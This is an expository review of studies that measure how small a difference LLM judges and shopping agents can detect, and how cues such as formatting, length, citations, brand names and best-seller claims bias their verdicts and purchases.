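Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured thresholds for 20 models that take both images and text. For most distortions, they made 50 increasingly distorted versions of each picture. For blur, they increased the radius from 1 to 10 in equal steps.

The model compared the original picture with each distorted version in turn, starting with the mildest, and answered whether there was a noticeable difference. A version counted as detected if the model answered yes, with an explanation that didn't contradict its answer, for that version and the next two. The threshold was the distortion level of the first detected version, averaged over many pictures. Twelve people also did the task, using a slider to find the mildest distortion at which they could see the picture flicker.

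| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.87 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 | 12.83 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 29.42 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 32.56 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 29.63 |
| JPEG compression (out of 100) | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 97.19 |

A lower number means that a milder distortion was enough. People usually noticed much smaller changes than the models did, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on compression. These two models nearly tied with people on blur, but this is weak evidence that they detect blur equally well. Level 1 was the mildest blur tested, and an average of about 1.25 means that this level was usually enough. A test with finer steps might have shown a difference between the models and people.

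These thresholds aren't 75% JNDs, and they depend on how readily a model answers yes. A model that ignored the pictures and answered yes at random half the time, with explanations that fit its answers, would get three yeses in a row fairly soon. Its average threshold would be roughly 8 to 12, depending on whether it gives a new random answer when the same pair comes up again. For differences in contrast, that is a better threshold than any model in the table achieved.

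The procedure never shows a model two identical pictures, a check that would expose this habit. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a test with planted medical errors, includes such a check by also counting how often judges flag correct cases as faulty.

Other features of the procedure can make a model look less perceptive than it is. For several of the smaller models, over 80% of responses were invalid, often because the explanation was missing, and each invalid response counted as a failure to notice the difference. When Chen and colleagues named the type of distortion in the question, four models' thresholds fell by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible stripes where colors should change smoothly).

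All of these models are now old, and few published studies have run the same test on newer ones. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemini Flash 3 a similar contrast task, but they used different images and a different scale, so the thresholds aren't comparable.

### Noticing a difference and knowing which option is better

Chen and colleagues asked whether two pictures differed, but a judge has to say which option is better. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call two pictures one JND apart if 75% of people can see a difference between them, and one just-objectionable difference apart if 75% of people choose the same one as closer to a perfect picture. So the blurred and speckled pictures mentioned earlier can be many JNDs apart and still be equally objectionable.

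With text, a judge can also notice a difference without knowing which option is better. Suppose two answers to a medical question recommend different doses of a drug. A judge may notice the difference every time, but if it doesn't know the correct dose, it can only guess which answer is better. Its threshold for noticing a difference would then be much lower than its threshold for judging quality.

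The quality threshold is the useful one for tests of bias, because a cue competes with the judge's sense of which option is better. People in this field often call that threshold a JND too, so it's worth checking what question the judge had to answer. Asking "which is better?" also avoids the problem of a model that says yes too readily. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the original was always the better picture, so a model that answered at random would have been right only half the time.

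### JNDs for text

Very little work has been done on the JNDs of text judges. Some studies apply related methods to numbers. For example, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that a Llama model's ability to compare magnitudes was in the human range by one standard measure, while a Mistral model's was not. But comparing magnitudes is different from comparing the quality of two answers.

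*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a just-noticeable difference (JND) for text quality. It used ten tasks with five requirements each, and answers that met between zero and five of them. A higher-level answer met every requirement that a lower-level one did, plus at least one more, so it was clearly better on the checklist. The two answers were also similar in length. Three older open models compared them in both orders and could declare a tie.

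With a gap of one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94%, and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. All three reached 100% at a gap of five. The 75% thresholds for the Qwen models were therefore below one requirement, but the steps were too coarse to locate them.

Llama's threshold was above one, but this may have little to do with its ability to tell good answers from bad. On 60 pairs that met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders 58 times. A judge that always does this scores 50%, even if it can tell which answer is better.

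Allowing ties also makes the success rate harder to interpret. When Usami and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to choose an answer only if it was materially better, its success rate at a gap of one fell from 94% to 50%, and the misses were now ties. The model may have detected the differences as well as before but treated them as too small to count, or the new instructions may have made it worse at detecting them. A success rate that counts ties as failures can't distinguish these explanations.

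Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend making people choose between the two options, without allowing ties. The same rule would help when testing models, though it wouldn't remove every effect of the set-up. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both how well three models separated right answers from wrong ones and how readily they expressed confidence. A reported JND should therefore come with the exact instructions and settings.

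### Unequal steps

Text quality has no single control like the blur in a picture, which is easy to increase a little at a time. An essay can get worse in its facts, its structure or its style, and a judge may be sensitive to one of these and barely respond to another. In *What is Good?* (2026), simplifying the vocabulary of well-written texts lowered a model's quality scores only slightly, while structure and voice were critical. A judge may also miss some deliberate changes entirely. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) responded, on average, to only 32% of the edits that should have changed their verdict.

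This matters for the invented staircase, which treats every planted error as one step. A summary with a single error that reverses the main conclusion may be easier to reject than one with three slightly wrong dates. Choosing the errors at random stops any one of them from dominating the result, but mixing easy and hard errors at each level still flattens the choice curve and can make the JND look larger. A separate ladder for each type of error is better, though each result would apply only to that type. For example, a JND of 2.5 wrong dates doesn't measure how well the judge detects bad arguments.

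Researchers can also space the steps by measuring what share of people prefer each version to its neighbor and converting that share into a distance. An AI judge's scores are a riskier basis for the scale, even if its rankings are good. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater mostly agreed on which versions of computer code were better, but the judge's scores put the versions 2.8 times as far apart as the human's did. The comparison used one rater and 20 pairs, so it's unclear whose scale was wrong.

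## What do adversarial minimal pairs isolate?

A minimal pair needs only two versions of each text, while a ladder of gradually worse answers needs many. The experimenter copies an answer, changes one thing and asks the judge which version is better. The meaning of a wrong verdict depends on the change.

Suppose someone asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:40 pm and the trip takes 95 minutes. A correct answer is "The trip takes 1 hour and 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 4:15 pm." This answer can produce three kinds of pair:

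| Pair | One answer | Other answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw pair | Arrives at 4:15 | Arrives at 4:05 | 4:15 |
| Cue pair | Arrives at 4:15 | Arrives at 4:15, in bold under a heading | No preference |
| Adversarial pair | Arrives at 4:15 | Arrives at 4:05, in bold under a heading | 4:15 |

A judge that gets the flaw pair wrong lacks sensitivity, because it has either missed the mistake or given it too little weight. If the test counterbalances the order of the options, no irrelevant feature can explain the error.

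The cue pair tests for bias. A single verdict for the bolded answer shows very little, because the judge had to pick one of the two. But if the judge picks the bolded answer 73% of the time across many such pairs, with the order counterbalanced, it is biased toward the formatting.

In an adversarial minimal pair, one answer has both a flaw and a cue, such as bold formatting. The pair is minimal only in that nothing else differs. A judge that picks the bold wrong answer may have been swayed by the formatting, or it may have missed the mistake and guessed. Results from adversarial pairs alone don't show which happened.

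Suppose a judge scores 88% on flaw pairs, which is 2 in log-odds, and picks the bold answer in 73% of cue pairs, which means the formatting has a pull of 1. If the two effects simply add up, the judge's log-odds on adversarial pairs are 2 − 1 = 1, for an accuracy of 73%. An unbiased judge that is worse at arithmetic could also score 73%, so detecting the bias requires comparing accuracy on adversarial pairs with accuracy on flaw pairs that contain the same mistakes. If accuracy on the adversarial pairs falls well below 73%, the formatting is doing more than adding a constant pull. For example, it may make the judge less likely to check the arithmetic.

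### Three early benchmarks

LLMBar (2023) is the best-known set of adversarial pairs. In each of its pairs, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially appealing distractions. JudgeBench (2024) is closer to a set of flaw pairs, with difficult questions that have an unambiguous right answer. RM-Bench (2024) gives every pair three levels of style, so the worse answer sometimes has the fancier style and sometimes the plainer one.

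*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 74%, GPT-4o 73.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 66.5%. Telling Claude to reason step by step before its verdict raised its score to 87%. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

We can't tell from Gemini 2.5 Pro's score how many of its mistakes the distractions caused, because it never judged the same pairs without them. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. When Soumik asked for each verdict in both orders and counted any disagreement between the two as a tie, GPT-4o's score fell to 62.3%.

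### Judges that hardly ever change their verdict

Most tests of bias check whether a judge's verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026) also tests whether the verdict changes when it should.

The judges assessed whether scientific sentences claimed more than their evidence supported. An AI model edited sentences that matched their evidence. Some edits should have changed the verdict because they made the claim broader (such as from "some" to "all") or more certain (such as from "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise"). Other edits changed only the formatting, clause order or formality.

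Three people then compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which. The study kept an edit only if at least two agreed that it had the intended effect. That left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

A judge can look sensitive just because it changes its verdict after almost any edit, so the study compared the judges at similar levels of stability. It converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off, chosen so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

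| Judge | Verdict unchanged after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

All seven judges score well in the middle column, which shows robustness, but ranking them by that column alone would be misleading. Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7-Flash would tie for first place, although they missed most of the real changes, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, would come fifth. A judge that always gives the same grade, whatever it reads, has a perfect robustness score, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity and no robustness. The study proves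 that neither score limits the other, so a test has to report both.

The levels of stability are only roughly equal, though. GLM-4.7-Flash gave such coarse grades that only two cut-offs were usable, and the one in the table held it to a stricter standard than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a looser cut-off, it would probably have caught more real changes. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are about equally poor at telling real edits from harmless ones. Llama 4 Scout does much worse in the right-hand column, but it also reacted to far fewer harmless edits.

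All seven judges noticed broader claims more often than more certain ones, averaging 38.3% and 26.2%. They noticed a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time and a missing hedge 21% of the time. The abstract reports how telling a model to be accurate affects both kinds of overclaiming, but according to the body of the paper, nobody has run that experiment yet.

The average of 31.9% comes from narrow quality gaps, because each edit changes a few words and leaves the sentence nearly as good as it was. It therefore doesn't show that these judges miss two-thirds of all mistakes. The study also doesn't measure how much worse each edit makes the sentence, so we can't tell which quality gap the result belongs to on a choice curve.

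### Similar accuracy, different bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether a judge's ordinary accuracy can substitute for a test of bias. They used JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from March 2026 with 4,504 pairs and 12 types of cue. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For most cues about writing style, such as length, confidence or attractive formatting, an AI model added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. Other cues changed the order of the answers, the surrounding text or an answer's stated author.

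Their bias rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present.

| Judge | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6% | 38.5% |

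More accurate judges generally had lower bias rates, but the second and third rows are an exception. Both are reward models, which score each answer separately, and both come from the same family of 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Their accuracy is almost identical, yet one has twice the bias rate of the other. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would miss the difference in bias.

The bias rate has its own weakness, because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 such changes, but it also changed 291 verdicts from wrong to right, even though the cues were supposed to favor the wrong answer. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 21.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias rate therefore mostly reflects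 bias, while much of Claude's reflects something else. Some of Claude's verdicts may have changed at random, some cues may have backfired, and the rewriting may have made some pairs easier to judge.

Zhou and colleagues argue that missing a factual or logical mistake is an error rather than a bias, and leave such tests out of the benchmark. The same distinction separates flaw pairs from cue pairs. It is sensible, but a cue can still cause a judge to miss a mistake, and only adversarial pairs will reveal that.

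### Which answer should carry the cue?

The adversarial pair in the train example puts the cue on the wrong answer because it assumes judges favor the cue. If a judge is biased against the cue, that bias makes it more likely to choose the correct answer, so the bias looks like good judgment.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared seven ordinary judges with eight typed decision models in October 2026. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and most are language models with extra training for this purpose. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much per verdict as the newer ordinary judges, so they could make automated judging much more common.

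The researchers put each of three cues on the worse answer in some pairs and on the better answer in others. The table gives accuracy, with medians for the five ordinary judges from 2026 and for the typed decision models.

| Cue | Judge | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | Ordinary judges, 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
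| | Typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | Ordinary judges, 2026 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | Ordinary judges, 2026 | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 100% | 42% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward citations and padding, and the newer judges are biased against both. A test designed around the old bias would add padding only to the worse answer. The 2026 judges score 98% in that case but 85% when the padding is on the better answer, so the test would miss their bias.

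The results for emotional tone also show a ceiling effect. Adding the tone to the better answer lowers the newer judges' accuracy from 97% to 30%, but adding it to the worse answer raises accuracy by only 2 points. With citations, accuracy starts at 67%, so both the gain and the loss are easy to see. They are about the same size in log-odds (1.4 and 1.5), as expected if the cue shifts the log-odds by a constant amount.

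Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased on a test if the cue clearly changes more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that change when they send the same prompt twice. For a test in which the better answer acquires a real flaw, they instead count the flaws that a judge overlooks. By this standard, the typed decision models were biased on an average of 5.5 tests out of 12, compared with 4 for the ordinary judges from 2026. The order of the answers swayed all eight typed decision models and none of the five newer ordinary judges. Five of the eight also followed a claim about what most people prefer. Two of these five are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary judges. The claim changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 and 27 in 100 for the models built on it, so turning a language model into a typed decision model can make a bias much worse.

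The probabilities also show which verdicts a cue can change. Most cues changed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9, as the choice curve predicts. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer overturned confident verdicts too.

In the test with a real flaw, an AI model broke the reasoning in the better answer, so the judge should have switched to the other one. The median typed decision model switched 96% of the time, and the median ordinary judge from 2026 did so 93% of the time. These rates are about three times the average in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The comparison is loose because the judges and tasks were different, but the size of the flaw is an obvious explanation, because broken reasoning damages an answer much more than a missing "may" does.

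### Separating length from quality

Longer answers are often better, so a judge's preference for length is hard to interpret. Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate length from quality. In 50 expansion pairs, an AI model lengthened a short answer without adding facts, so a judge should have no strong preference. In 25 truncation pairs, a complete answer of about 485 words was paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

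The expansion score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Expansion score | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation pairs are weak evidence by themselves, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get every one right, but they are useful as a control. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred short answers when the extra words were filler, but it always picked the long answer when the extra words mattered, so it wasn't judging by length alone.

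Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less obvious case because it does seem to favor longer answers, but length alone can't explain its results. On average, the longer answer was 2.5 to 3 times as long as the shorter one in both kinds of pair, yet Gemini's preference for it was much stronger in the truncation pairs. It must also have been responding to what truncation removed.

The control has only 25 truncation pairs, and a judge whose true accuracy was 89% would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. In the expansion pairs, the AI model that was supposed to lengthen the answers made 16 of the 50 shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every verdict by which answer was actually longer. The study has no adversarial pairs, in which the longer answer contains a mistake. Such pairs would test whether judges ever prefer a longer answer to a better one.

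### When an edit changes too much

All of these tests depend on the edit doing what the experimenter intended. If a supposedly irrelevant edit makes an answer worse, an unbiased judge will look biased.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* found this problem in its own edits. The AI model meant to add harmless padding to scientific sentences kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which are new claims. Annotators judged that 67% of the first batch had changed how much the sentence claimed. Better instructions didn't help, but a simple filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%. Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim, and the study dropped both kinds of edit that altered length.

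The tests by Lukassen and colleagues had no such check. They reused answers and rewrites from an earlier benchmark, CALM, without having people verify them again, and they acknowledge the risk. In the tests of emotional tone, both original answers are correct and the better one is just clearer. A dramatic rewrite could easily make it less clear, so some of the drop from 97% to 30% may be justified. Some rewrites changed nearly every ordinary judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which could mean that certain rewrites did real damage. The invented citations are similarly doubtful, since a judge that distrusts an implausible source may be right to do so. (Whether an endorsement counts as evidence is a version of the same problem.)

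Lukassen and colleagues did have a good control for one of their cues. Notes saying that an answer's author belonged to a particular social group changed about as many verdicts as a note saying the author was a software engineer. So the small effect came from adding a note at all, not from the group it named.

Using another AI model to reject bad edits can also remove the cases that matter most. For most kinds of edit, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the edited pairs and kept only those where its choice still matched the original human preference. This removed 1,496 of the 4,500 pairs, or a third. Some of the edits had presumably reversed which answer was better. In other cases, Gemini may have disagreed with the human preference from the start, or been swayed by the cue. Removing pairs where the cue swayed Gemini would make the benchmark easier, especially for judges with similar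 weaknesses, so the reported bias rates may be too low.

An early version of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had a similar problem. A checking model had to confirm that each edit made the claim stronger, and it rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more certain. Each time, its output identified the change but described it as unimportant. A test built from the edits it accepted would have contained only changes that AI models already treat as important. The study therefore used the model only for checks such as whether the facts had stayed the same, and had human annotators judge the effect of each edit.

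### The writer's fingerprints

A judge can also tell the answers apart by their style. If an AI model writes every flawed answer and people write the good ones, a judge can score well by recognizing machine-written text. BiasRecBench is open to this objection because Claude wrote the weaker options but usually not the best one.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures the problem with simple programs that use only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. In one set of science texts, where the labels recorded only how each text had been produced, such a program picked the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs. On four public benchmarks, it picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

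RewardBench, one of these benchmarks, was designed to keep a bias toward long answers from helping. As a result, always picking the shorter answer gives the right result in 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%, probably because each of its answers appears in several styles.

The studies reduced this risk in different ways. For the style cues, Zhou and colleagues had one model rewrite both answers, so both carry traces of that model's style. They also dropped pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, except when testing for length bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used models from three separate families to write the edits, check them and judge them, so no model judged its own family's writing.

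None of these precautions shows that a cue doesn't matter to the people who will read the answers. Soumik tested this for formatting by asking two people to choose between formatted and plain versions of the same content in 30 pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is rough, but it is a better target for the judges than an assumed 50%.

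## How large an advantage does it take to cancel a bias?

Researchers who test a judge on essays can count the verdicts that a cue changes, but they can't easily measure how much better an essay has to be to overcome the cue. With shopping agents, they can measure the required advantage in price. If an agent prefers headphones with a best-seller claim, researchers can gradually raise the headphones' price until the agent picks them only half the time. The extra price at this point, the parity point of the choice curve, is the claim's price-equivalent.

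### Raising the price until the cue stops working

Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials of this kind on seven models. They used six headphone pairings and six coffee machine pairings, and the two products in each pairing had the same star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One product's description had an extra sentence as a cue, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The model had to recommend one of the two products, and the one with the cue cost 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% more than the other. Testing one cue on one model took 1,152 trials, with 24 counterbalanced trials for each of six pairings at each of the eight prices.

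To find the price-equivalent, they averaged the choices over all six pairs and both orders. They then drew a straight line between the two neighboring prices where the share fell below one half, and read off where it crossed 50%. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Sentence on the more expensive product | Share at equal prices (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
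|---|---|---|---|
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Serial number printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

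(In the row about buyers keeping the product, the other product's description says that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it.)

In six of the cue conditions, the option with the cue won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so choice rates hardly distinguish these conditions, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The serial number was worth 2%, and the claim of 10,000 customers was worth 13%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

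When two products were identical except that one cost 2% more, and neither had an extra sentence, GPT-4o picked the more expensive one only 2% of the time. But the claim of 10,000 customers outweighed a price difference six times as large.

Cues can also rank differently when they are measured by the price premium needed to cancel them. At equal prices, the scarcity claim ("Only a few left in stock") won 95% of choices, while the framing that mentions how many buyers keep the product won only 72%. These rates correspond to log-odds of 2.9 and 0.9. But a premium of 1.6% was enough to cancel the scarcity claim, while canceling the framing took 22.3%. The framing took a larger premium to cancel because choices responded much less to price with it. Each percentage point of extra price lowered the log-odds by only about 0.1 with the framing, compared with 1.1 when there was no cue. A seller charging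 a much higher price would therefore gain more from the framing than from the scarcity claim, even though the scarcity claim is more effective at equal prices.

Although there were 113,472 trials, each condition has only six pairs of products, so the exact percentages are quite uncertain. A 10% higher price was enough to cancel the claim of 10,000 customers on one pair of headphones, but on another, GPT-4o still preferred the product with the claim when it was priced 26% higher, the largest premium tested. The average premium for this claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% depending on how the question was worded, and under one wording it rose above the average for the framing. Buecheler and colleagues trust the rankings and rough sizes but not the exact figures.

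Averaging over pairs can also hide the typical result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same claim had a price-equivalent of 1.8% when the six pairs were averaged first, but the median of the six separate values was 10%. On some pairs Claude stopped choosing the product almost immediately, so the average share fell below one half while the share on other pairs was still well above it.

### Pull divided by price sensitivity

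In the simple choice curve, the parity point is b/s, the cue's pull divided by the judge's sensitivity. A price-equivalent is therefore large if the cue is strong or if the model hardly responds to price. Suppose a cue has the same pull, 2 in log-odds, on two models. If each percentage point of extra price lowers the log-odds of choosing the cued option by 0.2 in the first model and 0.02 in the second, the price-equivalents are 10% and 100%.

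Amazon's Nova Micro is close to the second case. It picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time, whether that product cost 10% or 80% more. When the more expensive product carried the claim of 10,000 customers, the model still chose it about 70% of the time at more than double the price. Calling that a price-equivalent of over 110% would be misleading, because someone shopping with Nova Micro would overpay even without a cue. Buecheler and colleagues therefore leave such values out of their comparison of models. They also test every model on identical products without cues to measure how it responds to price alone.

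A low price-equivalent can also be misleading, because a bias that a small price difference cancels can still sway choices when prices are equal. A price difference of only 1.6% canceled the effect of the expert recommendation on Claude Sonnet, compared with 19.8% for GPT-4o. Yet at equal prices, Claude chose the recommended product 75% of the time.

A buyer cares about the money at stake, which the price-equivalent measures. But a developer trying to find out why a model overpays needs to know the pull and the price sensitivity separately.

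Price sensitivity also depends on the products being compared. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that shows an agent eight products at once. When the eight were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper one 99.5% of the time. In another experiment, the eight products were different items from Amazon, and the researchers randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, badges and positions. They then fitted a formula to the choices, in which the log-odds depend on the logarithm of the price:

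price-equivalent = exp(badge coefficient / −price coefficient) − 1

Claude's price coefficient was −1.62. If we apply it to the eight identical products, a 1% discount should raise the chance of picking the discounted one from 12.5% to about 12.7%. That prediction is far too low because price was the only difference between those products. When products also differ in other ways, a 1% discount rarely changes which one looks best.

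Price-equivalents from matched products and from mixed products therefore aren't comparable. An "Overall Pick" badge from the store was worth 92% of the price to Claude Sonnet 4, 65% to GPT-4.1 and 138% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doesn't mean the badge is several times as persuasive as an expert recommendation, even though these figures are several times larger than anything in the table for GPT-4o. The largest are also extrapolations, since about 95% of the randomized prices were within a factor of 1.8 of the original.

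### Telling the agent that price matters

Allouah and colleagues' agents had no instructions about what the customer wanted. Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" changed the results greatly. The table compares two prompts that differ only in that sentence. Both told the agent to ignore where products appeared on the page. The price-equivalents are calculated from the coefficients.

| Model | Price coefficient | Overall Pick coefficient | Price-equivalent of the badge |
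|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.76 → −5.64 | 0.69 → −0.01 | 48% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.75 → −9.24 | 0.58 → 0.09 | 39% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.04 → −6.61 | 1.48 → 0.29 | 107% → 4% |

The price coefficients grew three- to fivefold, and the badge's price-equivalent fell almost to zero. The stronger response to price explains only part of this fall. If the badge's effect on Gemini's choices had stayed the same, its price-equivalent would have fallen only to 25%, so the sentence must also have weakened that effect.

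Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that instructions could also strengthen a bias. Their agents browsed pairs of real products in a test version of an online store. Telling an agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of an expert endorsement. When told that the user valued them highly, the agent almost always chose the endorsed product, largely regardless of price and rating. Both responses follow the user's wishes, but the second makes the user vulnerable to fake endorsements.

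A price-equivalent is therefore specific to a model and a prompt. A result from a generic prompt describes what the model does when a customer gives no guidance, and it may not apply to a customer who asks for the cheapest acceptable option.

### Biases that only break ties

The scarcity claim swayed GPT-4o only when the prices were nearly equal. Such a bias breaks ties between equally good options, but a small real advantage overrides it. The expert recommendation outweighed a price difference that GPT-4o would otherwise have acted on almost every time. A choice test at equal prices gives nearly the same result for both biases, even though the tie-breaking one costs the buyer very little. A rival seller can still lose every sale to a tie-breaking bias if the products are equally good.

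A well-known brand name can have this effect. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand. One brand was real, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

The researchers then had the models choose between the real brand and an invented one with better specifications overall. The models picked the invented brand about 97% of the time. In a third experiment, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. With identical attributes, the invented brand won about 4 to 6% of choices. The smallest advantage tested raised that share to 64% for rating, 67% for price and 80% for number of reviews. Chu and Hou estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% discount or 1.6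 times as many reviews.

These thresholds are rough because no test fell between zero and the smallest advantage, which the published figures imply was 0.1 stars for ratings. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between the two results. If the invented brand's share jumped suddenly, the jump could be anywhere in that interval. Shopping sites usually show ratings to one decimal place, so a practical version of the finding is that the smallest visible difference was often enough. (Buecheler and colleagues' values below 2% have the same weakness, because 2% was their first price step. They treat anything below 3% as too small to measure reliably.)

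The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of choices with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, so the brand was a tie-breaker for those two models. With Claude, the invented brand won only 22%. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to 42.5%, where it leveled off. No rating advantage in the experiment made Claude choose the invented brand half the time, so the threshold of 0.075 stars doesn't apply to Claude.

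Claude may also have given too little weight to the ratings. In Allouah and colleagues' store, when one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 higher, the older Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7% of the time. GPT-4o failed 71.7% of the time, not much better than the 87.5% expected from guessing. Some models' explanations described the products as identical, while others mentioned the higher rating but dismissed it as insignificant or as a display error. A model can still choose a brand with a small disadvantage because it favors the brand or because it ignores the disadvantage.

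Chu and Hou also report that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how models ranked products, compared with 82.4% for ratings, prices and reviews. That small share doesn't show that brand hardly matters, because it depends on the range of products tested. Their products were clearly good, average or clearly bad, and differences that large account for most of the variation in rank. Among average products, the real brand had a mean rank of 1.5 out of 10, and the invented ones 5.6. A test limited to average products would have given brand a much larger share.

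The strength of the brand mattered too. Chu and Hou repeated the experiment with USB cables and batteries, and again the known brand won every choice between identical products. With a small rating advantage, an invented brand beat Duracell 67% of the time but Anker only 43%. This counts against the idea that models simply penalize unfamiliar names, because the invented battery and cable brands were equally unknown.

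### Matching prices and ratings

Cherep and colleagues removed the real differences between products in stages, instead of varying one advantage. They tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products at each stage, first with different prices and ratings, then with equal ratings, and finally with both equal. They used ten added messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", as cues. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, agents chose a product when the message favored it.

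| Model | Prices and ratings differ | Equal ratings | Equal prices and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
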